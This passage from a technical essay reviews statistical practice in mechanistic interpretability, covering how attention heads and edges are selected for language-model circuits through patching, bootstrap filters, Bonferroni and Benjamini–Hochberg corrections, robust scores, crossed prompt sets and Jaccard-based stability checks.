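| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
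| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter raised CPR in all six cases, though sometimes only slightly, but CMD got worse in four of them. On IOI, CMD more than doubled for GPT-2 and rose elevenfold for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of around 0.7 for circuits built from random edge scores, so the filtered circuits were still much better than chance.

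The two scores rank edges differently, which helps explain the split. For CPR, the selection takes edges with the highest signed scores first. As the circuit grows, it reaches edges with scores near zero, some of which lower performance, so dropping the uncertain ones keeps performance high. For CMD, the selection ranks edges by absolute score, because harmful edges are part of what the model does. An edge whose effect changes sign between samples can still be part of the computation, and the effects of many small omissions may add up. The CPR values also call for caution, because an average faithfulness near 3 means that the circuits favor the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 does. Leaving out heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused the same inflation.

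### Balancing positive and negative edges

For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues used a different remedy, the positive-negative ratio (PNR). Ranking by absolute score can put too many negative edges in a circuit, so they reserve a minimum share for positive ones. With a ratio of 0.6 and room for 100 edges, they first take the 60 most positive edges, then fill the other 40 places by absolute score.

On validation data, PNR alone lowered CMD in three of the six cases and raised it in the other three. For GPT-2 on IOI, it nearly halved CMD, from 0.041 to 0.022. Adding PNR to the bootstrap filter lowered CMD from 0.285 to 0.157 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, which suggests that part of the damage from the filter came from a poor balance of signs among the edges it kept.

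They also replaced the greedy selection, which adds edges one layer at a time, with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. When they combined PNR with this method and tested it on public test data, CMD improved in four cases out of six, but only slightly, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2. Tuning the ratio gave little control, since nine settings produced at most three distinct scores for any model and task. For CPR, they combined the bootstrap filter with integer linear programming, and again four cases out of six improved.

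*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the competition where these methods were entered, suggests that removing inconsistent components may bring a circuit closer to the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison doesn't support that as a general claim. The filter on its own made the match worse in most cases, and they chose PNR without the filter for CMD. Their entry did well on the competition's hidden test data, with a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 on IOI against 0.03 for plain EAP-IG, but the organisers' results don't isolate what the filter contributed.

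### A confidence interval that is too narrow

The filter's results also depend on how it calculates uncertainty. For each edge, Nikankin and colleagues take the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores over τ bootstrap datasets, and form the interval

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ

Each bootstrap score is an average over a whole dataset, so the spread of those scores, σ, already estimates the standard error, and an ordinary 95% interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing by a square root is correct when σ describes the spread of individual prompts. Here, dividing by √τ gives the uncertainty about what the average would be after infinitely many resamples of the same data. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the computer draws more resamples, even though the researcher has learned nothing new about the model.

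With ten resamples, the half-width is 1.96/√10 = 0.62 standard errors. If the threshold is zero, an edge passes if its score is at least that far from zero. Under a normal distribution, more than half of irrelevant edges would pass, compared with 5% for the ordinary interval. An edge that only just passes would have the opposite sign in about 27% of resamples, so the filter can keep the kind of edge it was meant to remove.

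A threshold above zero would make the filter stricter, but Nikankin and colleagues do not give the value they used. They varied the number of resamples, which also changes how strict the filter is under their formula. Going from 5 to 15 resamples produced no common trend in CPR across the six cases. For example, CPR rose from 3.16 to 3.20 for GPT-2 on IOI and fell from 1.39 to 1.08 for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice.

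The benchmark scores are still valid despite the error, because they measure the circuits however the researchers selected them. But the error makes passing the bootstrap filter weak evidence about any single edge. The fix is to compute σ from a few hundred resamples and use it without dividing it. Ten resamples give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. A correct interval would remove more edges, but we don't know how that would affect CPR and CMD.

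### Stable signs from general damage

A patch that merely breaks the model, making "Mary" and "John" equally likely, can also have an effect with a consistent sign. In noising, the effect is positive on every prompt where the model originally preferred the right name, which for GPT-2 small on IOI is nearly all of them. The effect would pass any sign test, and denoising would not reveal the problem, because the same damage has a positive effect there too.

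The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is a likely example of an effect that is real but not specific to the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked it out, the average logit difference changed sign, so the effect was larger than the model's entire preference for the right name. No other single MLP layer had much effect. McDougall and colleagues treat this layer's output as the model's "effective embedding", the representation of each word that later layers use. Removing it should disrupt almost any task, so its large and presumably stable effect on IOI reveals little about how the model tells the two names apart.

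Damage is less likely to produce a consistent negative effect, because the patch has to push the model further towards the right answer instead of bringing the two names' logits closer together. But a patch can still produce a negative effect by removing a large vector that has nothing to do with either name. The model's final rescaling, which brings the last token's vector to a standard size, then enlarges what is left, so all logit differences grow together. Researchers can check for this with pairs of unrelated words. If their logit differences grow by the same proportion as the one between "Mary" and "John", the component isn't specifically suppressing "Mary".

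### Real components with unstable signs

The sign test can also reject a component that belongs to the circuit. Head 10.7 does the same thing on every prompt, but this lowers the probability of the right answer on IOI and raises it on "All's fair in love and". A dataset with 50 prompts of each kind could therefore give about 50 positive and 50 negative effects, the split we would expect from an irrelevant head.

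In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found a neuron with a more literal change of sign in CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code. The task was to close the brackets in short lines of Python, which required the model to choose among single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets. When the neuron's activation is positive, its output promotes the three- and four-bracket tokens and suppresses the one-bracket token. When the activation is negative, the output does the reverse. The activation averaged −1.04 on prompts that needed one bracket and +1.29 on prompts that needed four.

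Whether this neuron has an unstable effect depends on the measure. If the measure is a fixed difference, such as the four-bracket logit minus the one-bracket logit, the neuron's contributions have opposite signs on the two kinds of prompt and nearly cancel in an even mix. If the measure is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, redefined for each prompt, the neuron supports the right answer on both kinds. Rai and colleagues read the contributions from the neuron's output and did not patch it, so the size of its causal effect is unknown. The same reversal could still appear in any patching experiment that mixes prompts with different answers.

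The remedy is to run the sign test separately for each kind of prompt, using groups chosen before looking at the effects. Choosing them afterwards makes the test invalid, because any set of random signs can be sorted into a mostly positive group and a mostly negative one.

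## Judging size against the other components

An effect of 0.4 logits with a consistent sign could come from a central part of the circuit or from a head that barely matters, because the typical size of a logit effect varies between models, tasks and prompts. If nearly every other head has an effect below 0.02, the head stands out. If thirty heads have effects between 0.3 and 0.5, it is ordinary, and the behaviour is either spread over much of the model or sensitive to almost any disturbance.

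### How large an irrelevant effect can look

Suppose m components are all irrelevant, and their measured effects are independent and normally distributed around zero. The typical (median) size of the largest effect, in either direction, is the value of z that solves

(1 − p(z))^m = 1/2

where p(z) is the probability that a single irrelevant effect lies more than z standard errors from zero. For 144 heads, z is 2.8. (The figure of 2.6 given earlier counted only positive effects.) The table converts this to logits, assuming that irrelevant effects vary between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3:

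| Irrelevant components tested | Largest effect in standard errors | In logits, one pair | In logits, average of 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 12 (one layer of heads) | 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 144 (all heads) | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 2,160 (all heads at 15 tokens) | 3.6 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 30,000 (edges) | 4.2 | 1.27 | 0.25 |

A sweep of 144 irrelevant heads using one prompt pair will usually contain an effect of around 0.85 logits, about a quarter of the clean logit difference of 3.34 in the running example. Using 25 pairs instead of one divides the noise by five. The largest effect expected from noise keeps growing slowly as more components are searched.

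The figure for 2,160 tests is slightly too high for the running example. Its two prompts are identical until the ninth of 15 tokens, and GPT-2's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so patches at the first eight tokens replace activations with identical ones. Only the other 1,008 patches can have any effect, which lowers the typical maximum to 3.4 standard errors. Correlation between heads usually lowers it further, while a few extreme prompts can raise it.

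Ratios can be just as misleading. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared the largest head effect in a layer with the median. When the head labels were shuffled, a random layer still had a ratio of 3.46. Pure noise would produce a similar ratio. The paper's main model has 24 heads per attention layer, and among 24 normally distributed effects, the largest is typically about 3.2 times the median in absolute size.

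### Plotting every effect

The simplest safeguard is to sort and plot all the effects, including the small and negative ones. A circuit made of a few strong heads appears as a few points far from a dense cluster near zero. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head's output at the last token on the IOI task. Again, the three name movers had the largest positive effects and head 10.7 had a strongly negative one.

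The order further down the list usually means much less, so a claim that a head ranks 40th rather than 70th deserves little weight. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patches in Llama-3.1-70B. The two sets of scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.983, which a few large effects can dominate, but their rank correlation was only 0.60. The top 20 heads still overlapped by 95%. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* likewise describes about 90% of heads as having effects near zero, ordered mostly by noise.

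The plot should show averages of signed effects. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) averages absolute values instead, because positive and negative effects often cancel across prompt pairs. This finds heads that matter in opposite directions on different prompts, but it also gives irrelevant heads a positive average when their effects are noisy. An irrelevant head whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 gets an average absolute effect of 0.24, and more prompts won't reduce it. A researcher who ranks heads this way needs to compare each head's average with the value expected from noise alone.

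### Robust scores

Researchers often measure how much a component stands out by counting how many standard deviations its effect is from the mean over all components. Zhang and Nanda used a cut-off of two. In a sweep of 144 irrelevant heads, about seven would pass that cut-off, and adding prompts wouldn't reduce that number, because the standard deviation across heads shrinks along with the effects.

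The rule can also be too strict when there is a real circuit, because the strong heads inflate the standard deviation used to judge the others. Suppose 140 irrelevant heads have effects with a standard deviation of 0.05, and four heads in the circuit have effects of 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 and 0.2. The standard deviation over all 144 heads is 0.23, so the head at 0.2 is less than one standard deviation from the mean.

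A robust score avoids this by using medians:

robust score = (effect − median effect) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the effects from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data are normal. Four extreme heads out of 144 barely change the median, so the denominator stays near 0.05 and the head at 0.2 scores about 4. With a cut-off of 3.5, an irrelevant head would pass in about one sweep in 15.

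Inflated standard deviations may partly explain why Zhang and Nanda's rule detected only seven of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, including just one of the three name movers. They conclude instead that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and manual inspection.

### Comparing like with like

A head should be compared with other heads. An MLP layer has a much larger output than a head, and GPT-2's first MLP layer affects almost any task, so putting heads and MLP layers on one scale makes every head look unimportant. Depth can matter too, because a change in an early layer passes through every later layer.

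Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used both kinds of comparison on GPT-2 small. The task was to copy the fourth word of a repeated sequence. Huang set heads to zero instead of patching them, and measured the fall in the right answer's log-probability. The five most important heads, chosen on 100 prompts, were then tested on another 100:

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability |
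|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 |
| Random sets of five | 0.029 |
| Random sets of five from the same layers | 0.051 |

Zeroing one of the top five components lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third, on average. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered it as much, so the p-value is 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws allow.

That p-value confirms that the differences between heads are repeatable, but not that the top five are specific to copying. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed between the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), and the top five from a ranking that stable will beat random sets. To test for specificity, Huang subtracted each head's effect on an arithmetic task. The top five still had an advantage of 0.139, against 0.011 for random sets, but p was 0.078, and in a larger rerun the advantage fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

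*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) identifies four heads in GPT-2 small that attend to repeated tokens at more than 30 times their baseline rate, while the other 140 are at or below baseline. It also reports that none of 10,000 random groups of four heads had a higher average. That comparison couldn't have failed, because these are the four highest-scoring heads. The evidence that they stand out is the gap in the plot between them and the other 140.

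The choice of comparison heads can also bias the result. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) removed high-scoring heads from Llama3-70B in order of their patching effects and, as a control, removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero when they removed the high-scoring heads, but in the control it reached zero only after they had removed almost every head. However, removing the lowest-scoring heads is least likely to do damage, and some of those heads may work against the right answer. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

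### Correcting for the number of tests

When an experiment covers many prompt pairs, each head can have its own p-value, based on its average effect and standard error. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cut-off by the number of tests:

keep a component if p ≤ 0.05/m

For 144 heads, the p-value cut-off is 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. To pass, an effect must be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, or about 4.2 if the standard error is uncertain because it comes from only 25 pairs. This limits the chance of any false positive in the whole sweep to 5%, however the heads are correlated.

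The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and suits a search for candidates. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components kept:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
3. Keep the first k components.

Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented sweep of 144 heads:

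| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00035 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00069 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.00104 | Drop | Keep |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.00139 | Drop | Keep |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00174 | Drop | Drop |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.00208 | Drop | Drop |

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, holds under any correlation, but for 144 tests it divides every limit by about 5.6.

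Mazaheri's study patched 42 components on an object-tracking task. The attention blocks at layers 39 and 48 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction with all four sets of donors, as did one head named in advance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) corrected 18 tests, covering six models and three kinds of intervention. After correction, activation patching was significant in all six models, with adjusted p-values no higher than 0.023. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages was not significant in three of them, which the paper attributes to causes such as a measure already at its ceiling. A correction covers only the tests included in it, so adjusting the 18 final tests doesn't account for any earlier search through hundreds of heads.

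### A permutation test on the largest effect

Bonferroni ignores correlations between heads, so it can be stricter than necessary. A sign-flip permutation test measures how large the maximum gets in the actual data. It assumes that an irrelevant head is equally likely to have an effect of +0.3 or −0.3 on a given pair, so reversing signs at random should make no difference:

1. Record every head's effect on every prompt pair.
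2. Flip a coin for each pair. On tails, reverse the sign of all the heads' effects on that pair, which preserves the correlations between heads.
3. Average each head's effects and record the largest average in absolute size.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold.
5. Keep every head whose real average is further from zero than the threshold.

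If no head matters, the chance that any passes is about 5%. If k of the B repetitions have a maximum at least as large as a head's real effect, that head's p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of repetitions can justify.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used this test with 5,000 repetitions on Google's Gemma 2-2B, which had to continue patterns such as ABA from examples. Of the model's 208 heads, 29 passed. The paper then patched 16 of them from a prompt with ten examples into one with none, and accuracy rose from 1% to 56%. Patching 16 random heads from outside the circuit gave 0.5%. The test couldn't detect negative heads because it recorded the largest average rather than the largest absolute average. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang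 and colleagues, 2026) selected heads with a similar sign-flip test, also at a 5% error rate for the whole sweep.

### Why the top effect shrinks

Passing a corrected test doesn't make the measured size accurate, because luck helps to put a head at the top of a sweep. How much its effect should shrink on fresh prompts depends on the noise. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and each measurement has standard error s, the best estimate is

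expected true effect = measured effect × τ²/(τ² + s²)

If τ = 0.1 and s = 0.3 with one prompt pair, the fraction is 0.1, so a measured effect of 0.85 should shrink to about 0.09 on fresh prompts. With 25 pairs, s falls to 0.06 and the fraction rises to 0.74, so a measured effect of 0.50 should shrink to 0.37. Real effects often have heavier tails than the formula assumes, with a few heads having far larger effects than the rest. The measured effects of those heads shrink less than the formula predicts.

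Kramár and colleagues recommend following a fast estimate with exact patches of the leading components. If the exact patches use the same prompts as the estimate, they don't correct for components that ranked highly by chance on those prompts. Huang avoids this problem by using a separate test set, as do Yang and colleagues, who chose heads on 20 prompts and removed them on another 20.

Naming the heads beforehand avoids having to search for them, so the result needs no correction for multiple tests. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about video, named two heads before the evaluation, and they ranked first and second of 32. There are 496 ways to choose two heads from 32, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1/496, or about 0.002.

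The analyst's choice of score and cut-off can also make a chance result look significant. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four heads important for other tasks all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a text-copying score, with p = 0.0013. Allowing for the other scores and cut-offs that the analysis could have used raised p to 0.0133, which is about ten times higher but still below 0.05.

### The other components are not a pure null

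The main objection to judging a head against its neighbours is that some of the neighbours matter too. The IOI circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, and others may contribute a little. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that in a 324-head model of gene activity, removing 20 random heads significantly reduced performance, while removing the heads that seemed to encode gene regulation did not. In Gemma 2-2B, patching random heads from outside the circuit into one-example prompts lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 9%.

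A plot describes the effects accurately, but if their distribution has heavy tails, they may decline smoothly with no obvious cutoff. A robust score works as long as most components are close to irrelevant. If half of them contribute, the MAD measures real effects as well as noise, and moderate members of the circuit don't stand out. The MAD can also be too small. When each head is patched at each token of the running example, more than half of the 2,160 effects are exactly zero, so the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. The researcher should drop the patches that can't change anything before calculating the MAD.

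Comparing a head with others in its layer is less reliable when that layer contains several of the circuit's heads. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are both in layer 9, so each makes the other look less exceptional. Excluding known circuit heads from the comparison solves this but makes the test easier to pass. A layer of 12 heads also gives the test little statistical power, because an irrelevant head ranks first by chance one time in 12.

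Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg compare each head's effect with zero, so strong effects in other heads don't distort its p-value. But an effect of exactly zero is rarely realistic in a connected network, so with enough data nearly every head is significant. Mazaheri found that 94 of 96 heads remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which did little to narrow them down.

In the permutation test, one strong head can raise the threshold enough that weaker heads fail. If a head's effects over n pairs have average μ and standard deviation σ, randomly flipping their signs gives averages that scatter around zero with standard deviation √((μ² + σ²)/n). In Gemma 2-2B with ten examples, the strongest head in the circuit's middle stage averaged 9.02 logits over at most 200 pairs. Its flipped averages alone would push the threshold above 1 logit, so a head with an effect of 0.8 logits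 would fail even if that effect were measured precisely. Dividing each average by its own standard error, recalculated after every flip, largely fixes this. Another option is to set aside the heads that pass and repeat the test on the rest.

### Significance, importance and where to cut

A p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the effect. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 100,000 prompt pairs, an effect of 0.0034 logits, about a thousandth of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI, would pass a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. In the gene-activity model, removing 20 random heads lowered the performance score only from 0.704 to 0.697, yet the drop had a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

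*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) separates statistical significance from size in a study that tracks how heads specialise but does not patch them. Benjamini–Hochberg correction alone kept most of the heads, while a minimum size of 0.1 kept a small minority. The paper attributes its short list of specialised heads to the size threshold, not the statistical correction.

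Circuit papers also have to choose a cut-off, and a fixed percentage does not settle where it should be. Keeping the top 5% of GPT-2 small's heads always gives seven, whether the real circuit has none or 26. Keeping every head with at least 10% of the largest effect makes membership depend on a single component. A head with an effect of 0.3 logits is excluded if the largest effect is 4 logits but included if it is 2. A cut-off based on share of the total has a similar weakness, because two heads can account for 90% of a negligible total effect. *Have I Seen Enough?* reports a minimum magnitude beside its share statistic for this reason.

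A better rule is to set the smallest effect worth explaining, in logits, before the sweep, and to keep only components whose corrected confidence interval lies wholly beyond that minimum. Random heads or control patches can help set it. The choice is still partly a judgment, so the researcher should show how the list changes when the minimum is halved or doubled. The minimum should also allow for backup heads, which can make up for part of a patched head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1 logit could show an effect of only 0.3.

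A head that falls below the cutoff may still matter, and failing a test is not evidence that its effect is zero. To check what a search has missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components left off the list and compare the runs that include a given component with those that don't. They test the hypothesis that at least one omitted component has an effect above some size, and look for the smallest size at which they can reject it. That size is an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the effect of any component the search missed, provided that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

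## Checking the effect across prompts and settings

An attention head can pass every test of effect size only because of one sentence pattern, one pair of names or one way of corrupting the prompt. Adding more prompts of the same kind won't expose this, because they all share the feature responsible. The researcher has to vary these features and the analysis settings to see which effects remain.

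### Building a crossed prompt set

A crossed prompt set includes every combination of options for the features being varied. A small one for IOI combines four sentence templates, three pairs of names, two name orders and three types of corruption.

The standard labels for the two name orders are ABBA and BABA, where A is the answer and B is the person giving the object. The running example is BABA because its names run John, Mary, John and then the answer, Mary. Starting the sentence with "Mary and John" makes it ABBA. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses an equal mix of the two, with templates in which the pair went to a place, had fun there or were working there.

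Combining every template, set of names and name order gives 24 clean prompts, and corrupting each in three ways gives 72 prompt pairs. Sweeping GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,464 runs, 10,368 of them patched. Using every combination lets us separate the features' effects. If every BABA prompt were about a store and every ABBA prompt about a park, a difference between them could come from either the name order or the place.

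Dropping prompts can undo this balance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. This filtering is common, but it limits the conclusions to those prompts. A researcher who drops a prompt from one combination should also drop its counterparts in the others.

Researchers can also vary other features of the prompt when the explanation of the circuit depends on them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) inserts "Mary was happy" between the two parts of an IOI prompt, so that both names occur twice. A model that only drops the repeated name could not choose between them. Another version mentions Mary three times, so a model that suppresses the most frequent name should give the wrong answer.

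### What each corruption traces

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the IOI prompt and the property each one traces. The table applies this idea to three imaginary heads. One detects that a name is repeated, one passes on the repeated name's position (first or second in the opening pair), and one passes on the name itself. Each entry shows whether patching the head could have an effect.

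| Names in the corrupted prompt | Repeat detector | Position head | Name head |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mary and John … Mary | No | No | Yes |
| Mary and John … John | No | Yes | No |
| John and Mary … Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the clean prompt, the names are "John and Mary … John", so the repeated name, John, comes first. The corruption in the top row repeats Mary instead, so the repeated name comes second. In the next row, Mary is repeated but comes first, so the position head gives the same output as in the clean prompt. A position head would therefore have a large effect under the first corruption and none under the second. Averaging the two would halve its effect and hide why the results differ.

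The corruption "Mary and John … John", which is not on Heimersheim and Nanda's list, leaves the right answer unchanged. Patching the position head from it can still lower the score, because later heads would then suppress the second name, which is Mary in the clean prompt. The clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, so the researcher should report the raw effect instead of dividing it by the gap between them.

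Differing results are better evidence of noise when the corruptions trace the same property. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" should have a similar effect to replacing it with "Robert". The researcher can use several names for each type of corruption and check that the results are similar before comparing types.

Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude of the random noise added to GPT-2 small's embeddings from 0.01 to 5 and found that the resulting circuits changed, with the overlap between circuits most variable at about 0.2. They conclude that a circuit depends on the strength of the disturbance. Sweeping noise levels is therefore a useful check on a result obtained with noise, but it doesn't show which property of the prompt the unstable components track, because no noise level corresponds to a named property.

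### Reading effects by cell

Each combination of options in a crossed set is a cell. Here are invented effects for one head, averaged over names within each cell:

| Template | BABA | ABBA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Park | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| School | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Office | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.80 |

The head has a strong effect in every BABA cell and almost none in any ABBA cell. Judged only by its average effect of 0.40 and standard deviation of 0.44 across the eight cells, it would seem weak and noisy. Because each template appears in both orders, the researcher can compare the orders within a template, so anything peculiar to the template cancels out.

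GPT-2 small's circuits seem to depend on name order. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, using two name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, and grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

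Name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small belongs to both groups but receives different information in each. In the BABA example, four earlier heads mark the answer's token with a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". In the ABBA example, the answer comes first, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Patching one of those earlier heads could therefore have a real effect in one order and none in the other.

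Franco and colleagues traced what drives each head's attention without patching anything, so they did not measure these effects on the answer. They used a language model to write the feature labels, and they call such interpretations suggestive. Their result for GPT-2 small also fits poorly with the finding by Wu and colleagues that the model often uses different circuits for different templates. The two studies used different methods, and a patching sweep over a crossed set would be a good way to settle the matter.

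Reading effects by cell makes it easier to mistake noise for a real effect. With 144 heads and eight cells there are 1,152 effects, and the largest one from an irrelevant head will typically be 3.4 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.8 with 144 effects. Each cell also contains only three of the 24 prompts, so its standard error is nearly three times as large as for the full set if the prompts are independent. It is better to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as BABA against ABBA, and to treat any other pattern as a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

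### When 24 prompts count as seven

Prompts from the same template tend to give similar effects, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. For equal groups, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between the effects of two prompts from the same template. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the total variance comes from differences between templates. With 24 prompts from four templates, the result is 24 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 7.

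| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 |

Adding hundreds of names to four templates barely helps, because the total can never exceed eight. Writing more templates helps a great deal.

Ignoring the correlation makes weak results look convincing. If effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, treating the 24 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.061, so an average effect of 0.20 is 3.3 standard errors from zero. If the correlated prompts are equivalent to only seven independent ones, the standard error is 0.115 and the same effect is 1.7 standard errors from zero.

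A bootstrap can take account of this if the researcher resamples whole templates:

1. Draw four templates with replacement from the original four.
2. Each time a template comes up, include all its prompts and all their corrupted versions.
3. Recalculate every head's average effect.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and use the spread of each head's averages as its standard error.

Resampling individual prompts would keep roughly the same mix of templates each time, so it would miss most of the variation between templates. This is acceptable only if the claim is limited to those four templates.

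Four templates are too few for any method to work well. A bootstrap that resamples them can draw only 35 different combinations, and its standard error comes out about 13% too small. Averaging the effects within each template and running a t-test on the four averages is safer, but the cut-off rises from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 3.18.

The sign-flip test described earlier has to change in the same way, with one coin flip per template. Four templates allow only 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125. With fewer than 13 templates, no head can meet the Bonferroni cut-off for 144 heads.

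The prompts also share names across templates. If effects depend on the names as well, resampling templates alone will understate the uncertainty. The researcher can resample whole name pairs instead and see whether the standard error is larger.

### How much circuits change with the data

An average effect may be stable even when the list of components selected from it is not. To measure how stable the list is, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring edges. They used GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, choosing a year later than the one in the prompt (Greater-Than), and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

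They compared circuits using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have 120 distinct edges in total, so their index is 80/120, or about 0.67. They would have to share at least 89 edges to reach 0.8.

The researchers changed the data in three ways: they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so their published averages cover different sets of tasks. The table adds averages over the IOI and Greater-Than results alone, calculated from their figures for individual models:

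| Change to the data | Jaccard, published | Jaccard, same tasks | Circuit error, published | Circuit error, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New data | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the published averages, circuits from paraphrased prompts have half the error of circuits from new data, but the difference almost disappears when the two are compared on the same tasks. On those tasks, the bootstrap circuits look even less stable than they do in the published averages.

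Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap overlap to sampling noise, and take the higher overlap for the other changes as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between new samples of the same size, so the bootstrap and new data should give similar results. The results differ greatly for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, where the average Jaccard index rose from 0.39 under the bootstrap to 0.86 on new data, and the circuit error fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Resampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in quality. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as the size of the datasets or of the circuits.

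They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In their own bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, with an index of 1.00. The same model scores 0.67 on IOI.

The threshold is harder to reach for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of 5/7, or 0.71, while two 200-edge circuits that share 199 edges have an index of 0.99. A Jaccard index therefore needs to be reported with the circuit size.

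A stable circuit can still be inaccurate. On new subject-verb data, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits shared most of their edges, with an average overlap of 0.80, yet they disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts.

### Instability at the cut-off

Méloux and colleagues attribute the unstable circuits to the variation in single-prompt effects described earlier. They infer from this that each edge has a low signal-to-noise ratio, which makes it hard to find a stable circuit from a limited sample.

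A circuit search averages an edge's effect over many prompt pairs, so variation between pairs matters less than it would for a single pair. If an edge's standard deviation is half its mean, its average over 25 independent pairs is ten standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent pairs give the same result. The argument is weaker when prompts are correlated, and for the many edges with very small means, but variation of this size should not hide a strong edge.

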